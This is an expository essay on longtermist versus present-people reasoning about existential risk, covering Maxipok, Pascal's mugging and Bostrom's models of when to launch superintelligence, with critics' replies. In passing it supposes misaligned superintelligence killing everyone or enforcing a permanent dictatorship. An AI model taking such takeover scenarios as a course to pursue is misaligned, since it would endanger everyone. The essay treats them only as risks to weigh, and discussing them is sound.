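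Readers objected that a collapse of technology would be dreadful for the people who lived through it, and that many of the disasters that might cause one would also kill a great many people. One reader thought that an AI imposing its values on the world was just the familiar problem of making AI safe. Another answered that a human regime could do the same, and that the question was what to prioritise. Many things would be terrible for people now, and a permanent catastrophe stands out among them only if the long-term future counts.

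Someone who counts only living people has strong reasons to oppose a dictatorship, for example, but hardly cares whether it lasts 80 years or 80 million. That person would compare it with other present evils and might well give malaria a higher priority. A longtermist cares above all about whether the regime can ever end, and so would worry more about surveillance and automated police that made rebellion impossible than about a crueller dictator whose regime would end when he died.

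The probabilities need not be small. Ord gives a 1 in 50 chance this century to the group of human-made risks that includes permanent dictatorship. So the main disagreement, as with refuges, is about whose lives count. Tiny probabilities become the issue only when a particular project is very unlikely to affect the outcome.

The post acknowledged that most attention and money goes to extinction risks. This focus fits Alexander's view that the two ways of thinking rarely differ in practice, but it could also mean that longtermists are neglecting some work their own view recommends.

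### Improving the future as well as securing it

Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. The rule therefore places no value on turning a fairly good future into an excellent one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this is a mistake even for people who care only about the long term.

The paper divides the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. P₀ and K₀ are their values if somebody simply wastes the available time or money, and P₁ and K₁ are their values if that person acts. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the action adds

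(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the gain from making survival more likely, and it is the only term that counts under maxipok. The second is the action's trajectory impact, the gain from making the surviving world better.

The two arguments can support opposite choices. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, and a strong world government would eliminate that risk. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase control over citizens, making civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted.

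| | Without a world government | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival (P) | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if humanity survives (K) | 100 | 95 |
| Expected value | 99 | 95 |

The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

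This example doesn't depend on counting future people. If the government made life 5% worse straight away, someone who cared only about their own life would also give up 5% of its remaining value to avoid a 1% risk of death. They would disagree with a longtermist only if the harm took a century or more to appear, because people alive today would then get the protection without the harm.

Bostrom defends the rule by arguing that most possible futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. If so, the only way to make much difference is to move humanity from a very bad future to a very good one. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons to think most futures fall into these two groups, including the following two. One is that any civilisation that advances far enough will gradually discover what is good and pursue it. But an immortal dictator might discover what is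 good and not care. Another is that the best possible use of matter and energy may be so much better than any other that every future without it is almost worthless by comparison. Even then, different groups may divide up space and use their shares differently, so the future could have any fraction of its possible value.

The remaining reason to accept Maxipok is that value may have an upper limit low enough for any flourishing civilisation to come close to it. Many people would find a peaceful world of 100 billion very happy people about as good as a future needs to be. Capping the value of outcomes is also one way to refuse Pascal's mugger. A person who refuses on those grounds has more reason to accept Maxipok, since there may be little left to gain once humanity is safe.

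The paper replies that misery seems to have no corresponding limit. If happiness has a cap and misery doesn't, even a one in 10²² chance that somebody fills the reachable universe with suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. But this reply relies on a tiny probability of an enormous harm, so it may not persuade someone who capped value to avoid such reasoning. The argument that different groups may divide up the future is stronger, because it doesn't rely on a remote possibility.

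*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some actions taken now, besides preventing a catastrophe, could still matter in a million years, because advanced AI might enforce a constitution forever, and settlers who reach a star system first might be able to defend it indefinitely. According to the paper, a permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. It suggests temporarily banning claims to resources in space, requiring countries to renew major treaties regularly, and making sure that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI.

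Distributing power widely and renewing treaties regularly could also help people alive today, but rules for distant star systems would do almost nothing for them. The case for such rules therefore depends on benefits to future people, and sometimes also on small probabilities. A permanent settlement may be fairly likely, but the chance that a particular treaty clause survives until then and changes the result may be tiny. A longtermist who ignores tiny probabilities could support broad preparation for the settlement but refuse to spend a career on one clause.

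### Strange projects with minute chances of success

It is hard to decide when to stop pursuing scientific research that has a small chance of an enormous effect. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, asks whether a theory that went beyond quantum mechanics might make computers, and so AI, far more powerful. He would prefer humans to discover such a theory while they can still influence how AI develops, and wants a large collaborative effort to look for it. He gives a 1% probability to one route by which new physics would transform computing in the medium term. He adds that even if his probabilities were 1,000 times too high, multiplying them by the possible impact would still give very large numbers.

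He recalls that colleagues in the collider dispute resisted even the basic point that a risk's importance depends on its impact as well as its probability. He now also warns about the opposite mistake, because Pascal's mugging shows that too many improbable hypotheses with enormous stakes can make sensible decisions impossible. Before acting on one, he wants reliable limits on its probability and impact, and a search for other hypotheses that might matter as much.

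Suppose Kent's 1% is right, a research programme has a 10% chance of ensuring that humans make the discovery first, and there is a 1% chance that this decides whether humanity has a long future. The programme then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing that future, and a longtermist who ignores tiny probabilities could reasonably fund it. If Kent's 1% is 1,000 times too high, the chance falls to 1 in 100 million, and that longtermist would stop funding it. Someone who counts every probability would still value the programme at a million lives if 100 trillion were at stake. Both count the same future people and disagree only about whether to count such a small probability.

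That doesn't mean an expected-value maximiser has to fund the programme. AI safety work may be more likely to secure the same future for the same money, in which case Yudkowsky's advice to choose the more likely project applies.

That advice is not enough when the stranger project promises a larger payoff. Wilkinson's positronium research has an infinite payoff, so its expected value is higher than that of any project with a finite one. Someone maximising expected value might still do better to work on existential risk, because if humanity survives, it could do the same research later, with more knowledge and probably a better chance of success.

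## How fast to build advanced AI under each argument

Delaying advanced AI has a drawback that most other precautions lack, because AI that works well could cure diseases and save lives. How long a delay is justified depends heavily on whether future people count or only people alive now. Bostrom has considered both views, in papers 23 years apart, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

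Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that someone who wants as much good as possible, whoever enjoys it, should care far more about safety than speed. Delay wastes energy across the universe that could support vast numbers of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a little of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years, 10 million years is 1% of it.

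At that rate, removing a one-in-a-billion risk is worth delaying AI by a year, and removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth delaying it by 1,000 years. A longtermist who ignores tiny probabilities would not delay AI to remove either risk, but would delay it to remove a 10% risk.

But something else could destroy humanity during the delay. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7% per century from causes other than AI, or just under 0.08% a year. If safe superintelligence would end those dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Waiting a year to remove a one-in-a-billion risk is therefore not worthwhile, but if the risk from AI is 10% or 20%, the wait needs to remove only a small fraction of it.

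### The same question for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe.

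His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

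(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
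|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The benefits needed to justify a launch can be much smaller at the risk levels that worried experts often mention. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, a successful launch only has to add about four and a half years to the average life. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and counts only people alive today could therefore prefer launching immediately to never launching.

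### How long to wait for safer AI

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and safety work cuts that risk by a fraction g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p × e^(−rt), and the average person can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p × e^(−rt))/m₁ years.

The first term is the time a person lives before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the length of life afterwards. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which takes

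t* = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] years.

If the risk is already below that level, waiting only lowers life expectancy, because the average person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year of delay.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
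| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years in the top row, but a reader of the forum version recalculated the figure as 31, and the formula supports the correction.

If safety research progresses very slowly, an early launch is better because people would die waiting for little extra safety. If it progresses very quickly, the best delay is also short because researchers soon finish most of the work. The best delay is longest when progress falls between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

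Under the model, people who would launch early also have a strong reason to fund safety research. If the risk starts at 20%, raising the yearly cut in risk from 10% to 50% increases life expectancy from about 1,120 years to about 1,270. The research is valuable whether or not future generations count, so the disagreement is mainly about delay.

### Discounting, better lives and a late pause

Discounting future benefits makes centuries of extra life worth less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the simplest model's limit falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

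A higher discount rate can lengthen the best delay before launching superintelligence, but it can shorten the delay if superintelligence would also make life better. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the quality of life stays the same after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

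Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, typical risk aversion lengthens the best delay in the same example from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

A more detailed version separates the AI's development time from a pause before its full release. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, the AI already exists and carries a 20% risk. Safety work cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 10%.

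If the AI would normally take five years to develop but people could build it sooner, a similar scenario favours skipping those five years and still pausing for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements.

Safety tests would replace a fixed launch date with a rule that depends on the test results. In one scenario, testing raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because reassuring results justify launching earlier, which shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

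### The same model with future generations

Bostrom left the case for future generations to later work, but his model is easy to adapt. If the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity has a long future, the reason not to wait is the 0.08% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, rather than deaths from old age. If a successful launch ends all such risks, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is that 0.08%. The table compares the results when the risk from AI starts at 20%.

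| Yearly cut in risk | Living people only: delay | Risk at launch | Long future: delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% | 103 years | 7% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% | 31 years | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 7.5 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% | 2.8 years | 0.03% |

Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would get the same results, so the longer delays do not depend on tiny probabilities. The results rely on safety work continuing to cut the risk at the same rate, perhaps for decades, and on governments being able to enforce the delay without making matters worse.

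People who care only a little about future generations might also accept a long delay. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years.

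### What the 97% figure leaves out

Bostrom does not present his results as policy advice. He excludes unfamiliar considerations such as the moral status of digital minds. In the forum discussion, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He thinks this approach may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by studying each part separately.

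Bostrom also denies that the 97% figure marks an acceptable risk. A reader pointed out that by the same arithmetic, killing 97% of people for certain would be worthwhile if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the figure shows only where life expectancy stops rising, and that the simplest model leaves out fairness and people's dislike of risk. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop.

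Using average life expectancy also hides conflicts between people over when to launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 10 years left to live does best with a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left does best with a launch in nearly 13 years. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

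Another reader doubted that everyone would get the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and a risk of about 1 in 80,000 would cancel the gain. If 1% of people got it, the average would rise to 53.6 years, and a 25% risk would be acceptable under the model, even though 99% of people would risk their lives and gain nothing. Other critics feared outcomes worse than death, which the models leave out, such as a permanent dictatorship run by whoever controls the AI.

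### Children, consent and the end of the world

People also care about things besides their own health and lifespan. Jan Kulveit, a critic in the forum discussion, wrote that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and a world they can understand. In Kulveit's view, the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner who ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and the two may roughly cancel out. He accepted that the wish for the world to continue would need the separate analysis he had set aside.

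People's wish for humanity to continue may matter a great deal. A critic who posts as habryka asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. They would surely call it a catastrophe, but it would not count as a loss in Bostrom's models. The critic added that the same reasoning could have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people can give future generations less weight than themselves and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

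The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for speed while leaving himself room to say, when challenged, that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom states that restriction clearly and repeatedly, but Häggström worries about what policymakers will do with the conclusion.

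### From near-certain doom to a ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. They argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped, *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*).

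According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, their proposed ban would have governments forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight and make AI research a crime. An international coalition would sabotage data centres that broke the rules. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they argue that countries could build on existing methods for verifying treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

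If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a ban makes sense even for people who care only about themselves. In Bostrom's basic model, never launching is also the best choice when the risk is 99% and can't be reduced. If safety work cut that risk by 10% a year, it would be best to wait about 16 years. But at a 95% risk with no safety progress, it is best to launch immediately, unless people discount the future or dislike risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is merely likely therefore needs a further reason to support a permanent ban, such as concern for future generations or a refusal to gamble with other people's lives.

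According to Lawfare, near-certainty is unproven because the book does not settle how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Bostrom warns that a pause could push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent because nobody agrees to lift it. A reader replied that many of these problems would arise only if a pause failed. Governments choosing a policy still have to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom thinks it is less risky for a leading developer to slow down voluntarily while it is ahead, but he estimates that any such lead is only a few months.

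### MacAskill's warning about accelerationists

In his 2022 reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill warned that teaching people about AI without persuading them to care about future generations could backfire. They might realise how much they stood to gain from AI, perhaps even digital immortality, and decide that the danger was small by comparison. They would then become accelerationists, people who want to develop AI as fast as possible. He thought this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

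Some writers do combine those views. The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* challenges the idea that extinction risk calls for a different kind of analysis from other policy questions, an idea it traces to *Astronomical Waste*. In the discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, a defender of acceleration objected that counting 10²³ potential people makes everyone alive today count for almost nothing. That commenter's case for speed also relied on the risk being low, whereas Bostrom's model can favour an early launch even when the risk is high.

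### What people would gain by waiting

The case for speed also depends on how people would fare without superintelligence. If medicine alone could raise life expectancy to 700 years, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to 50%. If medicine could provide the full 1,400 years, no risk would be acceptable unless superintelligence also made life better. In the version with a late pause, in a scenario where the risk starts at 80%, lowering the death rate to match a 1,400-year life expectancy lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years.

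One reader complained that Bostrom modelled such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it was. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. Two people who agree that the risk from AI is 20% can therefore disagree about how fast to build it because they expect different progress in medicine, even if neither counts future generations.
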